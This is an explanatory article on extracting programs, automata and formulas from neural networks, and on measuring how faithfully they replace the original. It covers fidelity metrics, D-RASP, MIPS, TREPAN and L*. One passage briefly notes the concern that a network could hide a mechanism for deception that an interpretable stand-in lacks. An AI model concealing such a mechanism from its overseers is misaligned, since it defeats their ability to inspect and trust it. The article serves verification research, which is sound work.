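# Replacing a neural network with an algorithm extracted from it: fidelity, failure off-distribution and verification

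## What does it mean to replace a network with an algorithm extracted from it?

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights. Training gradually changes the weights until the function's outputs fit a set of examples, but nobody writes down the rule that the finished network follows. Researchers can sometimes recover such a rule as a short program, a table of states and transitions, or a much smaller model. This recovered version, called the surrogate, could then run in place of the original, called the source network. Whether the replacement is sensible depends on how closely the two match, and on which inputs.

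### What is inside a network, and what researchers take out of it

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers that successive layers update. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, write the update at layer $\ell$, leaving out some rescaling steps, as

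$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h$ stands for the vectors at all positions and $h'_\ell$ is their value once the attention term has gone in. The attention term is the sum of several attention heads. Each head works out, for every position, how much weight to put on the other positions, and adds a weighted mixture of what it reads there. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) handles one position at a time: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. After the last layer, one more matrix produces the logits, a raw score for each possible next token, or for each class if the network is a classifier. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, and the network's decision is usually the option with the highest score. An older design, the recurrent neural network, reads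 its input one item at a time and carries a hidden state forward.

Interpretability research studies what happens between a network's input and its logits, and often produces a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections said to carry out one behaviour. Researchers test a circuit by ablation, which means replacing a component's output with zero, an average, or its output on another input, and observing what changes. A circuit is still a piece of the network and needs the network's weights to run. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* that a circuit also usually applies only to inputs of a particular length and template. They wanted programs that work at any length, and extracted some from small transformers trained on algorithmic exercises. The programs are written in a dialect of RASP,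 a small language whose operations mirror those of a transformer.

A standalone surrogate takes the same inputs as the source network and produces the final output without running that network. Many extracted programs do less. For example, *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) replaces single attention heads with Python functions while the rest of the language model runs as before.

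### Explaining a network versus running something else

Most surrogates are built to help people understand a network's decisions while the network goes on making them. An error in such a surrogate misleads the person using it but doesn't change any decision. When a surrogate replaces the network, it makes the decisions itself, so its errors become the system's errors.

*Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze, 2021) describes linear models that could either explain a network or replace it. The network, DR-CAML, reads hospital discharge notes and predicts which of 8,922 billing codes apply. Wood-Doughty and colleagues trained one linear model per code to imitate its predictions, mainly to explain them. For a high-stakes case, they suggest first checking that the network and the linear model agree on that prediction, a sensible precaution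 that is possible only while the network is still running. They also observe that where readability matters more than accuracy, the linear models could replace DR-CAML outright, and that one could then ignore how well they match it and judge them only by how well they predict the true codes.

An extracted program can be easier to run, read and verify than the network it replaces. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks on simple tasks and converted them automatically into Python. One network had learned to add binary numbers. The program extracted from it keeps a single carry bit. At each position it outputs 1 if an odd number of the three bits (two digits and the carry) are 1, and it sets the next carry to 1 if at least two of them are. This is the standard textbook method. It needs only a handful of elementary operations per digit, where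 the network needs matrix multiplications, and a person can read it in a minute. It is also simple enough that Michaud and colleagues could prove, using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, that it adds any binary numbers correctly, including ones outside the test set.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose this replacement as a general programme. They argue that networks beat other methods at learning because training can follow a gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would change the error. A search through all possible Python programs has no such guide. This advantage ends with training, after which the network is one parallel way of computing among many, and they expect no loss of performance from running verified conventional code instead.

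Replacing a network with an extracted algorithm depends on the assumption that whatever the network learned has a description short enough to write out and verify. This is true for binary addition, but nobody has shown it for a large language model. Tegmark and Omohundro think such models look too messy inside to verify easily, which is why they want to convert them to algorithms. Extraction results so far are much more modest. Michaud and colleagues obtained fully accurate programs for 32 of 62 tasks, nearly all of them short exercises on lists of bits or integers. The 30 failures included checking whether brackets balance.

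### How to measure a match

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the source network's, whether or not either is correct. It can be defined precisely in several ways, which can give different results for the same network and surrogate. Here, $f(x)$ and $g(x)$ are the decisions of the source network and the surrogate on input $x$, and $D$ is the distribution of test inputs.

The agreement rate is the share of inputs on which the two decide alike:

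$$A_D(f,g) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,f(x) = g(x)\,].$$

In practice, testers estimate fidelity from a sample of inputs, and the result depends heavily on whether they count matching tokens or matching inputs. Huang and colleagues count an input as a match only if the program and the transformer choose the same token at every position that contributed to training, and they call an extraction faithful if at least 90% of inputs match. With twenty such positions per input and independent errors, a program that agrees with the transformer on 99% of tokens would match on only about 82% of inputs, which is below the 90% threshold.

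Average KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares probabilities instead of decisions. If $p_f(y \mid x)$ and $p_g(y \mid x)$ are the probabilities that the two assign to output $y$, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D} \sum_y p_f(y \mid x)\,\log \frac{p_f(y \mid x)}{p_g(y \mid x)}.$$

The KL divergence between the network's output probabilities and the surrogate's is zero when they match and grows as they differ, but a low value does not guarantee the same decisions. If the network accepts an input with probability 0.51 and the surrogate with 0.49, the divergence is under 0.001 but the decisions are opposite. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the divergence is about 0.23, yet both accept. The measure also works badly for some surrogates. A program that only answers yes or no gives the other answer probability zero, so the divergence is infinite wherever the network gives that answer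 any probability.

Both of these are averages, so a rare disagreement barely moves them, however grave it is. The worst-case difference removes the averaging. It needs a declared domain $X$, an explicitly stated set of inputs such as "all bracket strings of up to 40 characters", and takes the largest gap between the two sets of logits $z_f$ and $z_g$ anywhere in it:

$$\max_{x \in X}\ \max_y\ |z_f(x)_y - z_g(x)_y|.$$

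If this number is $\varepsilon$, the two must decide alike wherever the network's top logit leads the runner-up by more than $2\varepsilon$.

The strictest standard is exact equivalence on the declared domain, meaning $f(x) = g(x)$ for every $x$ in $X$. A single input on which they differ refutes it. Huang and colleagues prove an even stronger form, which covers the scores as well as the decisions. They show that for any GPT-2-style transformer whose normalisation steps behave exactly like linear operations, there is a program in their language with the same input-output behaviour. The size of that program grows exponentially with the size of the transformer, so they prune it to make it readable. For the pruned version, they measure an agreement rate instead of proving equivalence.

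### A surrogate that counts brackets

For example, a network might correctly recognise balanced brackets, accepting "(())" and "()()" but rejecting "())(", where the third bracket has no opening bracket to close. Someone then extracts a surrogate that checks only whether a string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. They test it on balanced strings and on unbalanced strings made by flipping a single bracket in a balanced one.

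Flipping one bracket always makes the counts unequal, so the surrogate rejects every unbalanced test string, accepts every balanced one, and agrees with the network on all of them. More tests of the same kind would never reveal a fault.

Only 16 strings have length four, so it is easy to check them all. Six have two brackets of each kind, and two of those are balanced. The surrogate accepts the other four, "())(", ")()(", ")(()" and "))((", but the network rejects them. The surrogate and the network therefore agree on 75% of the 16 strings. They agree on all eight strings that the flipping procedure can reach, but on only half of the other eight.

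Even a high agreement rate means little unless we know which inputs it was measured on. Among all strings of length 40, the counting surrogate agrees with the network on about 88%, while a program that rejects every string agrees on 99.4% because balanced strings are so rare.

An extracted algorithm can match a network on ordinary data even when the network computes something else. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers on bracket strings that were either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so counting brackets and checking their nesting always gave the same, correct label. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. On strings with equal counts but wrong nesting, some followed the nesting rule, others counted, and a small group used only the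 first bracket. Because counting always gives the right label on the ordinary data, a counting surrogate would agree with each of the 270 networks at least 99% of the time there, including those that don't count.

### Matching the network, meeting the specification, working the same way

A surrogate can be judged by its fidelity to the source network or by whether it meets the specification, the independent statement of what the correct output is. In the bracket example, the specification is "accept exactly the balanced strings". The source network happens to meet it, so the surrogate violates the specification wherever it differs from the network. If the extraction had started from one of the networks that count brackets, the same surrogate could have matched its source on every string and still violated the specification. A correct bracket checker would then have met the specification but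 had low fidelity to the source.

The medical coding study reports both comparisons. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 for yes-or-no decisions that penalises both missed codes and false ones. Pooled over all codes, the linear models scored 0.416 against DR-CAML's decisions and 0.326 against the true codes. DR-CAML itself scored 0.536 against the true codes. Yet the linear models reached 0.995 out of 1 on a measure of ranking alone, which is based on whether the codes DR-CAML chose get higher scores than the rest. Wood-Doughty and colleagues attribute part of that gap to outputs that they had not scaled as probabilities. Even so, the ranking figure alone would make the linear models seem nearly interchangeable with the network, although their decisions did not match its decisions closely.

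The Dafny proof for the binary adder shows that the program meets its specification. It does not show that the recurrent network adds correctly beyond its test set, so the program and the network may still disagree on some inputs. That gap may not matter to someone who wants a working adder, but it matters a good deal when the network is the only standard available, as is usual with language, where nobody can write the specification down.

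Mechanistic match is the further claim that the surrogate computes its answer by the same steps as the source network. Matching outputs do not establish this, because many settings of the weights can implement the same function, as Schiffman (2026) stresses in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, and so can many programs. Michaud and colleagues extracted two programs from a single network trained to add the last five numbers in a list, depending on whether they first simplified the weights. One program stores the five most recent numbers and adds them. The other updates five variables that start at 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0, yet returns the same sums on every list. Similarly, the textbook method for balanced brackets keeps a stack of the brackets still open, but *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) reports that transformers trained to near-perfect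 performance on balanced brackets of several types do not typically show stack-like attention patterns. A stack-based surrogate could match every answer such a network gives and still misdescribe how it works.

How much it matters whether a surrogate works by the same steps as the network depends on the use. Barez and colleagues worry about interpretable stand-ins because the original may still contain a mechanism for deception even if researchers find none in the stand-in. That worry is much weaker when the surrogate replaces the network, because researchers can then inspect the code that runs. A shared mechanism is still useful as evidence, since it gives a reason to expect the surrogate and network to agree on untested inputs. Matching outputs on a test set don't provide that reason by themselves, and the bracket counter shows that the two can still disagree on other inputs.

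If a network has only 16 possible inputs, we can check whether the extracted algorithm agrees with it on every one. But there are about a trillion binary strings of length 40, and no one could list every possible input of ordinary text. We then need other ways to determine how far the agreement extends beyond the inputs already checked, and what evidence would justify replacing the network with the algorithm.

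## How are programs recovered from a network's weights?

A network's weights determine its output on every possible input, so a program derived from them by exact steps alone would match the network everywhere, and nobody would need to test the match. For an ordinary transformer, though, the exact program is far too long to read, and researchers need to test the approximations that shorten it.

### Rewriting a transformer as a program

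Huang and colleagues call their programming language D-RASP, short for Decompiled RASP. A D-RASP program begins with two variables, one for the token at each position and one for the position itself. The language has four operations. `select` scores how much each position should draw on itself and on each earlier position. `aggregate` turns those scores into weights and takes a weighted average. An element-wise operation applies a function to each position separately, as an MLP does, and `project` converts a variable into logits.

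The translation from transformer to program is mostly a matter of multiplying out brackets. Before the first layer, the vector at position $i$ is $E t_i + P p_i$, where $t_i$ and $p_i$ mark the token and the position, and $E$ and $P$ are the network's tables of token vectors and position vectors. An attention head has a matrix $Q$ for the position that reads and a matrix $K$ for the position it reads from. Its score for position $i$ reading from position $j$ is

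$$(E t_i + P p_i)^\top Q^\top K\,(E t_j + P p_j).$$

This expands into four terms, which pair token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each term becomes one `select` line with its own matrix. The token-with-token matrix, $E^\top Q^\top K E$, has one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary, and each entry measures how strongly one token attends to another. A person can read this matrix directly, unlike $Q$ and $K$, whose rows and columns don't correspond to tokens.

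The expansion only works if everything between one layer and the next is linear, and layer normalisation is not. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, which is different for each vector. Huang and colleagues assume that a constant can stand in for that division:

$$\frac{x-\bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\epsilon}}\,\gamma+\beta \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; (x-\bar{x})\,\gamma'+\beta.$$

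If the two sides are equal, the program and the network have exactly the same outputs, but in a trained network the two sides are at best nearly equal. Huang and colleagues therefore tune the constants $\gamma'$ to keep the outputs close to the original ones, and they accept the assumption if the altered network still matches the original on at least 90% of inputs. This leaves some error even before any lines are removed from the program. Developers can also fine-tune a language model until the assumption holds, apparently with little loss of performance, but a program extracted afterwards would match the fine-tuned model rather than the original.

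The exact translation doesn't explain the MLPs either. It copies each one whole into the program as a function, so an exact program can still contain neural networks.

The program is also enormous, because it keeps a separate variable for every route information can take through the network. In a layer with four heads, each variable can bypass the heads or go through any one of them, so one variable becomes five. Huang and colleagues usually also split each MLP into separate functions of one variable each, which doubles the number again. Over four layers, the count goes from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000. Each head needs a `select` line for every pair of variables, so the 2,000 variables that enter the fourth layer account for 16 million lines alone. The whole program has 16,201,616 lines, compared with 56 for a one-layer network with the same number of heads. Splitting the MLPs is an approximation,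 because the new functions have to be refitted. Without the split, the same calculation gives 331,700 lines for the four-layer network, which is still far too many to read.

### Cutting the program down

Most of those lines turn out not to matter. To find the ones that do, Huang and colleagues put a switch on every connection. A connection that is switched off passes on a learned constant in place of its real signal. They then train all the switches together to minimise

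$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{network}\,\|\,\text{pruned network}) + \lambda \cdot (\text{expected number of connections}).$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter program and a worse match. The method tries many values of $\lambda$ and keeps the shortest program that matches on at least 90% of inputs. It never writes out the 16 million lines. It first removes whole connections between components, then individual routes through the components that remain, and finally single `select` terms.

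After pruning, they try to replace what is left with entries from a library of simple operations, such as "attend to the previous position" or "keep only the largest entry". They use a matrix from the library if the program keeps at least 95% of the match accuracy it had after pruning. Where nothing in the library fits, they push the matrix entries towards zero and whole numbers. During this last tuning, they optimise the program for the task itself and only require its match with the network to stay above a minimum. This could pull the program towards the right answers where the network gives wrong ones, which helps if the aim is to meet a specification but not if it is to copy the network.

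The library covers only 34% of the `select` operations in the published programs, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the MLPs. A person has to interpret the rest from heatmaps and sample inputs. The program for sorting numbers has five lines, but one of them contains a table with more than 150 rows and columns, and another is still a small neural network.

### Two extracted programs

The best result is for finding the most frequent letter in a string. The program has three lines:

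1. Average the token variable over all positions so far, which gives each token's share of the string.
2. Use each letter's share as its logit, and ignore the markers for the start and end of the string.
3. Apply softmax.

The string "babcb" has seven tokens, including the two markers. The letter b has a share of 3/7 and every other token has 1/7, so the answer is b. Huang and colleagues got this program from both the one-layer network and the four-layer one. The four-layer network's program shrank from 16,201,616 lines to the same three. The final programs matched their networks on 99% and 100% of test inputs. Ten one-layer networks that started from different random weights also all gave the same program.

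Even here, the match is established only for the kind of input tested. Huang and colleagues extracted essentially the same program from a network that finds whether 0 or 1 is more common in a string, and made sure no string had equal numbers of each. On a tied string, the program gives 0 and 1 the same score. The network presumably scores one of them higher, but the match accuracy doesn't show which.

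The second program copies a list with no repeated items. Given "14 23 6 9" and a separator, the network must write out the same four numbers and stop. The program first records, at every position, which token came just before. To choose the next output, it finds the position where the recorded token matches the current one, and copies the token at that position. For example, if it has just written 23, it finds the 6 that came after 23 in the list and writes 6. Special handling of the separator starts the copying, and a small constant in favour of the end marker stops it when there is nothing left to copy. Interpretability researchers had already found this mechanism in language models and named it the induction head. The program depends on the items being unique. If 23 occurred twice, two positions would match and the program would blend the tokens there.

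### Which transformers could be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested whether they length-generalised, meaning they stayed accurate on inputs of up to 150 tokens. They found networks that did so on eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, and the method recovered programs for them. On the other three tasks, no network length-generalised and the method recovered nothing. Those tasks were copying strings with repeated symbols, adding binary numbers, and parity, which means deciding whether the number of 1s is even.

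They also trained networks on 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. Fourteen networks length-generalised, and nine of those could be decompiled. The other five had perfect accuracy at every length tested, but replacing the division in layer normalisation with a constant changed their outputs too much. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to replace a network, because even one with perfect test accuracy may not yield a program.

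Huang and colleagues argue that networks length-generalise because they have learned short programs, and that failing to decompile a network that doesn't length-generalise is itself informative. The overall pattern supports this, but there are exceptions in both directions. When they retrained networks from different random starting weights, two of the ten trained on three interleaved majority problems could be decompiled, although none of the ten length-generalised. On a copying task, all ten length-generalised but only seven could be decompiled. Requiring programs to match the network only on inputs of up to 50 tokens helped in some cases. Of six networks that were nearly perfect on those inputs but poor on the longest ones, three could be decompiled this way.

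All of these successes are judged by the 90% threshold, measured on sampled inputs. That seems reasonable for asking whether trained transformers contain simple algorithms. If five lines of code reproduce 90% of a network's answers on long lists, the network is unlikely to be doing something entirely unrelated. But a deployed program has to get the remaining answers right too. The network that sorts numbers was right on 97.8% of lists within the training length and on 100% of longer ones. The program extracted from it matches the network on 90% of lists and sorts 90% correctly, so replacing the network with it would mean failing on one list in ten. Two of the published programs fell below the threshold, one from 92% to 80% and the other from 94% to 86%, because the library substitutions were made after the 90% check.

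The sampled inputs can also leave out whole categories. For brackets nested at most four deep, the extracted program counts brackets, allowing a closing bracket only if one is still open and allowing the string to end only when the counts are equal. Checking at every step avoids the mistake of the surrogate that compares only the totals. However, all the strings used for the formal languages were valid, and the network's task was to list the symbols that could come next. The match accuracy therefore doesn't measure how the program handles malformed strings such as "())(", which a deployed bracket checker would need to catch.

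The networks were tiny by current standards, with at most four layers and vectors of at most 256 numbers, and each was trained on a single task. The method also requires a network that encodes positions the way GPT-2 does, and most newer language models don't. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model probably couldn't be written as a simple RASP program, though parts of one might be.

### From recurrent networks to Python

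Michaud and colleagues had already extracted correct Python programs from recurrent networks for tasks including binary addition and parity, on which the transformers failed. Their method, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), relies on the idea that a recurrent network trained on bits or integers is a finite-state machine. Such a machine is always in one of a limited set of states, and a table gives its next state and output for each input.

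MIPS trains its own networks instead of starting from an existing one. It tries many sizes and looks for the smallest network that makes no errors on a test batch of 65,536 examples. Sixteen of the 62 tasks needed only a single number as the hidden state, and the largest hidden state had 81. To simplify the weights, MIPS first re-expresses the hidden state in coordinates that make the matrices as plain as possible, and adjusts the matrices to compensate. These changes of coordinates are exact, but the next step, rounding any weight within 0.01 of a whole number, is an approximation.

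The next step is to find the discrete states. Michaud and colleagues plotted about 10,000 hidden states of the network that adds binary numbers, and the states fell into four tight clusters. Four clusters can encode two bits, here the output bit and the carry. When a network stores integers, its hidden states lie on a regular grid. For example, if the hidden state is a single number that takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5. The values are therefore $1.5k + 0.2$ with $k = 1, 2, 4, 5$, and the network is storing the integer $k$. Once every state has a label, MIPS can write the network's behaviour as lookup tables. It then searches for the shortest formula that reproduces each table and puts the formulas into a Python loop.

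In that example, $k = 3$ never occurred. The formula still gives an answer for it, but that answer is an extrapolation, and the network might do something else if it reached that state. The final check doesn't settle this, because a task counts as solved if the Python program gets every test answer right. The network got them all right too, so the two agree on the test set. Beyond the test set, agreement depends on whether the network is the discrete machine that the clusters suggest.

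When MIPS fails, it usually produces no correct program, which is much safer than producing one that is slightly wrong. In some of the failures, noise in the hidden states put a few wrong integers into the lookup table, so no simple formula fitted it. Michaud and colleagues note that a person could often look at such a table and see the right rule. In other failures, the network wasn't a finite-state machine. To find the most common integer so far, it kept track using a continuous quantity, which has no clusters to find. D-RASP needs three lines for nearly the same task. The transformer's solution was easy to express in that language because attention heads compute shares by averaging and D-RASP is built around averages. The carry bit suits a machine with a few discrete states. Whether an algorithm can be extracted seems to depend as much on the type of network and the language used to write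 the algorithm as on how hard the task is.

The success rate of 32 out of 62 is also slightly inflated, because Michaud and colleagues dropped any task that their networks had not learned perfectly. Someone with an existing network of fixed size that makes a few errors would have a lower chance of success.

### Networks trained to be convertible

Another approach is to restrict the network before training so that it is easy to convert into a program afterwards. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) does this with a modified transformer. An ordinary transformer adds the output of every component into one shared vector, where the signals overlap. In a Transformer Program, each component writes to its own slot, and each attention head reads exactly one named variable for each of its inputs. Each head attends to a single position. The value at the reading position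 determines which value the head matches, and the head copies from the nearest position that has that value. The MLPs become lookup tables.

Gradient training needs settings that can change gradually, but the settings here are all discrete choices. Friedman and colleagues therefore train probabilities over the options and push these toward 0 or 1 during training. At the end, they take the most probable option for each choice and convert the resulting network to Python. The program is guaranteed to give the same output as that network on every input. No other method in this section guarantees this for programs of a usable size.

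The constraints on a Transformer Program limit what it can learn. On seven small tasks, with strings of at most 8 or 16 symbols, five of the programs were more than 99% accurate. Another reached 98.4%, and the program that lists tokens in order of frequency reached only 75.7%. Performance got worse with longer strings and larger vocabularies, and in the hardest setting the programs were more than 50 percentage points behind standard transformers. Friedman and colleagues mostly blame the training, because for many of these tasks they could write a perfect Transformer Program by hand that training didn't find. The programs did better than a standard transformer at labelling the names of people, places and organisations in news sentences, with an F1 of 76.1 out of 100 compared with 70.5.

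Exact conversion doesn't guarantee a sensible algorithm either. One exactly converted sorting program has about 300 lines and reproduces its network perfectly, including any errors that a test set happens to miss. It is more than 99% accurate on strings of up to eight tokens, but it works partly by rules of thumb. For example, one of its attention heads checks whether the string contains a 1 when filling the early positions and whether it contains a 4 when filling most of the later ones. The D-RASP program for sorting is much less accurate, but it contains a recognisable method, which is to find the smallest number larger than the current one.

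Zhang and colleagues followed the same strategy in 2026 with the Discrete Transformer, another variant that Huang and colleagues describe as built for symbolic interpretation. D-RASP borrows from this family by keeping a separate variable for each route through the network, but it works on transformers trained in the normal way. Transformer Programs cannot be extracted from an existing network. One could train a Transformer Program to imitate that network, but the exact conversion would then guarantee only that the program matches the imitation, not the original network.

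### Fitting formulas to components

Symbolic regression is the search for a formula that fits a table of inputs and outputs. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) applies it to single components of a trained network. The software runs the network on sample data and records a component's inputs and outputs. A genetic algorithm then mutates and recombines candidate formulas and keeps the best one at each level of complexity. The user picks one of these to replace the component in the network. Unlike the other methods here, this one uses only the component's behaviour and not its weights. The formula is an approximation, and its accuracy is limited by the fit and the sample data.

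Recovering a program works best when the network component it comes from has a small, well-defined task. Tan and colleagues trained networks to predict how particles accelerate under four different forces, and looked for the force law in the component that handles pairs of particles. When they limited that component's output to two numbers, to match the two dimensions of the simulation, they recovered the correct form of the law in all eight cases (two outputs for each of four forces). When they allowed it 100 numbers, they recovered the correct form in only four of the eight. The two versions predicted the accelerations about equally well, so accuracy could not be used to tell which one would yield the right formula.

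A formula can also predict a system better than the network it imperfectly copies. In another experiment, a network learned the Lorenz system, a set of three equations with chaotic solutions, from a single long trajectory. Replacing its central MLP with formulas raised the mean squared error on later parts of that trajectory from 8.18 to 15.65, and retraining the layers around the formulas lowered it to 12.66. But on 200 new trajectories with random starting points, both versions with formulas had much lower errors than the original network. Tan and colleagues suspect that the MLP had overfitted to its one trajectory. The replacement is better for a user who wants correct predictions, even though a fidelity test on the original trajectory would have counted against it.

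Language models are much harder, because the search becomes unmanageable as the number of input variables grows. To replace MLPs in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model with 28 layers, Tan and colleagues first compressed each MLP's input to 32 numbers and its output to 8. They measured the damage by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting real text. Replacing one MLP raised perplexity by 0.444 and made the model 2.4% faster. Replacing four made it 9.8% faster but raised perplexity by up to 3 points. These were the layers where replacement did the least harm, so replacing MLPs in other layers would probably raise perplexity more.

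Most of that loss came from compressing the MLPs' inputs and outputs. When Tan and colleagues did only this and kept the original MLPs, perplexity rose by almost as much in most cases. Better formulas would therefore help little unless they could handle many more variables. Perplexity measures how well the altered model predicts real text, so these figures don't measure how often it would choose the same next token as the original model.

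Tan and colleagues also applied the method to the inputs and outputs of a whole language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which they asked to add pairs of three-digit numbers. The search found $x_0 + x_1$, but the rule that weighs accuracy against complexity selected a more complicated formula, whose extra terms they attribute to systematic errors in the model's arithmetic. One of those terms, $x_1/(x_0 - 70.16)$, is small for most three-digit numbers but equals −3,125 for 70 + 500. That sum is just outside the range used to fit the formula, and there is no reason to think the language model would make the same mistake.

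## How are rules and automata learned by querying a network?

Methods that read a network's weights work only on certain architectures, but any network gives an output for any valid input. Researchers can therefore choose inputs, record the network's outputs and fit a surrogate to them. Each run, called a query, gives the network's exact output for only one input, so the surrogate's quality depends on which inputs the method tries and how it decides when to stop.

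### Decision trees grown from a network's outputs

In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced a method called TREPAN. It produces a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the input that ends in a class. Ordinary tree learners run short of data, because every question divides the training examples between two branches and few are left near the bottom. TREPAN makes up new inputs that would reach the branch in question and labels them with the network, so it can consider at least 1,000 inputs before it settles on each question. It always extends the tree at the node $n$ with the highest value of

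$$\text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n)),$$

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the estimated share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network.

With at most 15 questions each, the trees agreed with their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test examples across four datasets. They were also more accurate than trees trained directly on the data, although on one dataset the difference was not statistically significant. One weakness is that TREPAN draws each feature's value separately. If the inputs are patient records, it may combine an age with symptoms that rarely occur at that age. The tree is then partly fitted to the network's behaviour on artificial records, but the published fidelity was measured only on real data.

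### Learning an automaton with L*

A decision tree needs a fixed list of features, which strings of varying length don't have. The usual surrogate for a network that accepts or rejects strings is a finite automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that accepts or rejects a string based on the state it ends in. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) extracts such automata with L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987.

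L* uses two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the network accepts a particular string. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton accepts exactly the same strings as the network and, if it doesn't, returns a counterexample, a string on which the two differ. The algorithm builds a table with beginnings of strings as rows and possible continuations as columns. Two beginnings belong to the same state of the automaton if, for every continuation, the network accepts both resulting strings or rejects both.

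Suppose a network accepts strings that have an even number of a's and an even number of b's, the example that *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026) uses to introduce L*. The algorithm would proceed like this:

1. The network accepts the empty string but rejects "a" and "b". L* therefore needs a second state, and takes "a" to represent it. The network accepts "aa" and rejects "ab", so every row now looks like one of the two states, and L* can propose an automaton.
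2. In this automaton, "b" always leads to the rejecting state, so it rejects "bb". The network accepts "bb", which is therefore a counterexample. L* adds the continuation "b" to the table, and this separates "b" from "a", because the network accepts "bb" but not "ab". There are now three states.
3. The next proposal wrongly accepts "aba". Adding the continuation "a" separates "ab" from "a", and the fourth state completes the automaton.

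The finished table has one row per state, with 1 for accept and 0 for reject:

| Beginning | No continuation | Then "b" | Then "a" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ab | 0 | 0 | 0 |

L* finds the smallest finite automaton for a language if one exists and every query is answered correctly. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) gives the running time as polynomial in the number of states and the total length of the counterexamples. *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) provides a machine-checked proof of the algorithm. But the guarantee depends on correct answers to the equivalence queries, and running a neural network is not enough to get them.

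### Replacing the equivalence query with a search

Running the network once is enough to answer a membership query, but an equivalence query covers infinitely many strings. Limiting their length doesn't help much. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) that, in the worst case, a method that uses only the network's outputs and must never wrongly declare a match has to try every string in the domain.

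Weiss and colleagues therefore also use the recurrent network's hidden state. They divide the space of hidden states into regions and treat each region as one state of a second automaton, called the abstraction. To find the transitions from a region, they take the first hidden state that landed in it, feed the network each possible symbol from that state, and record which region the next hidden state falls in. They explore the abstraction and the automaton proposed by L* in parallel, starting with the shortest strings, and pair each region with a state of the proposed automaton.

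If the network and the proposed automaton classify a string differently during the exploration, that string is a counterexample. The other possible conflict is that two strings, $w_1$ and $w_2$, lead to the same region but to different states of the proposed automaton. L* never proposes an automaton with redundant states, so for some continuation $s$ the automaton accepts one of $w_1s$ and $w_2s$ and rejects the other. Weiss and colleagues run the network on both strings. If it disagrees with the automaton on either, they have a counterexample. If it agrees on both, the region contains hidden states that behave differently, so they split the region and restart the exploration.

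Every counterexample found this way is real, because Weiss and colleagues check the network's decision on the string before using it. The automaton therefore never has more states than the network's behaviour requires. A verdict of "equivalent" shows only that the exploration ended without a conflict. The abstraction follows a single hidden state from each region, and other hidden states in the same region may lead somewhere else. As Weiss and colleagues note, the proposed automaton can match the abstraction without matching the network.

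This happened in one of their experiments, where the search accepted a two-state automaton for a network trained on a five-state language. They report only the average agreement for this network and two others, which was 93.5% on random strings of length 1,000. If the other two automata agreed with their networks almost perfectly, as similar ones did, this one agreed with its network on only about 80% of strings.

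### Agreement, and errors in seemingly perfect networks

To test the method, Weiss and colleagues trained recurrent networks of two common types, GRUs and LSTMs, on languages whose correct automata they knew. Seven of these were the Tomita grammars, a standard set of small languages that includes the one traced above. Extraction recovered the correct automaton for all seven in under two seconds each. They also generated random languages and compared each automaton with its network on 1,000 random strings per length. If an extraction hadn't finished after 30 seconds, they took the last automaton proposed. These are some of the results for languages with three letters:

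| Three networks each | States in correct automaton | Extraction time | States in extracted automata | Agreement at length 10 | Agreement at length 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, hidden size 50 | 10 | 30 s limit | 11, 11, 155 | 99.96% | 99.93% |
| GRU, hidden size 100 | 10 | 11.0 s on average | 11, 10, 11 | 100% | 99.93% |
| GRU, hidden size 500 | 10 | 30 s limit | 10, 10, 10 | 100% | 99.90% |
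| LSTM, hidden size 100 | 5 | 2.9 s on average | 5, 5, 2 | 92.96% | 93.46% |
| LSTM, hidden size 500 | 10 | 30 s limit | 10, 9, 10 | 92.30% | 93.43% |

In 36 of 54 such experiments, the search ended with a verdict of "equivalent" on exactly the language the network was trained on.

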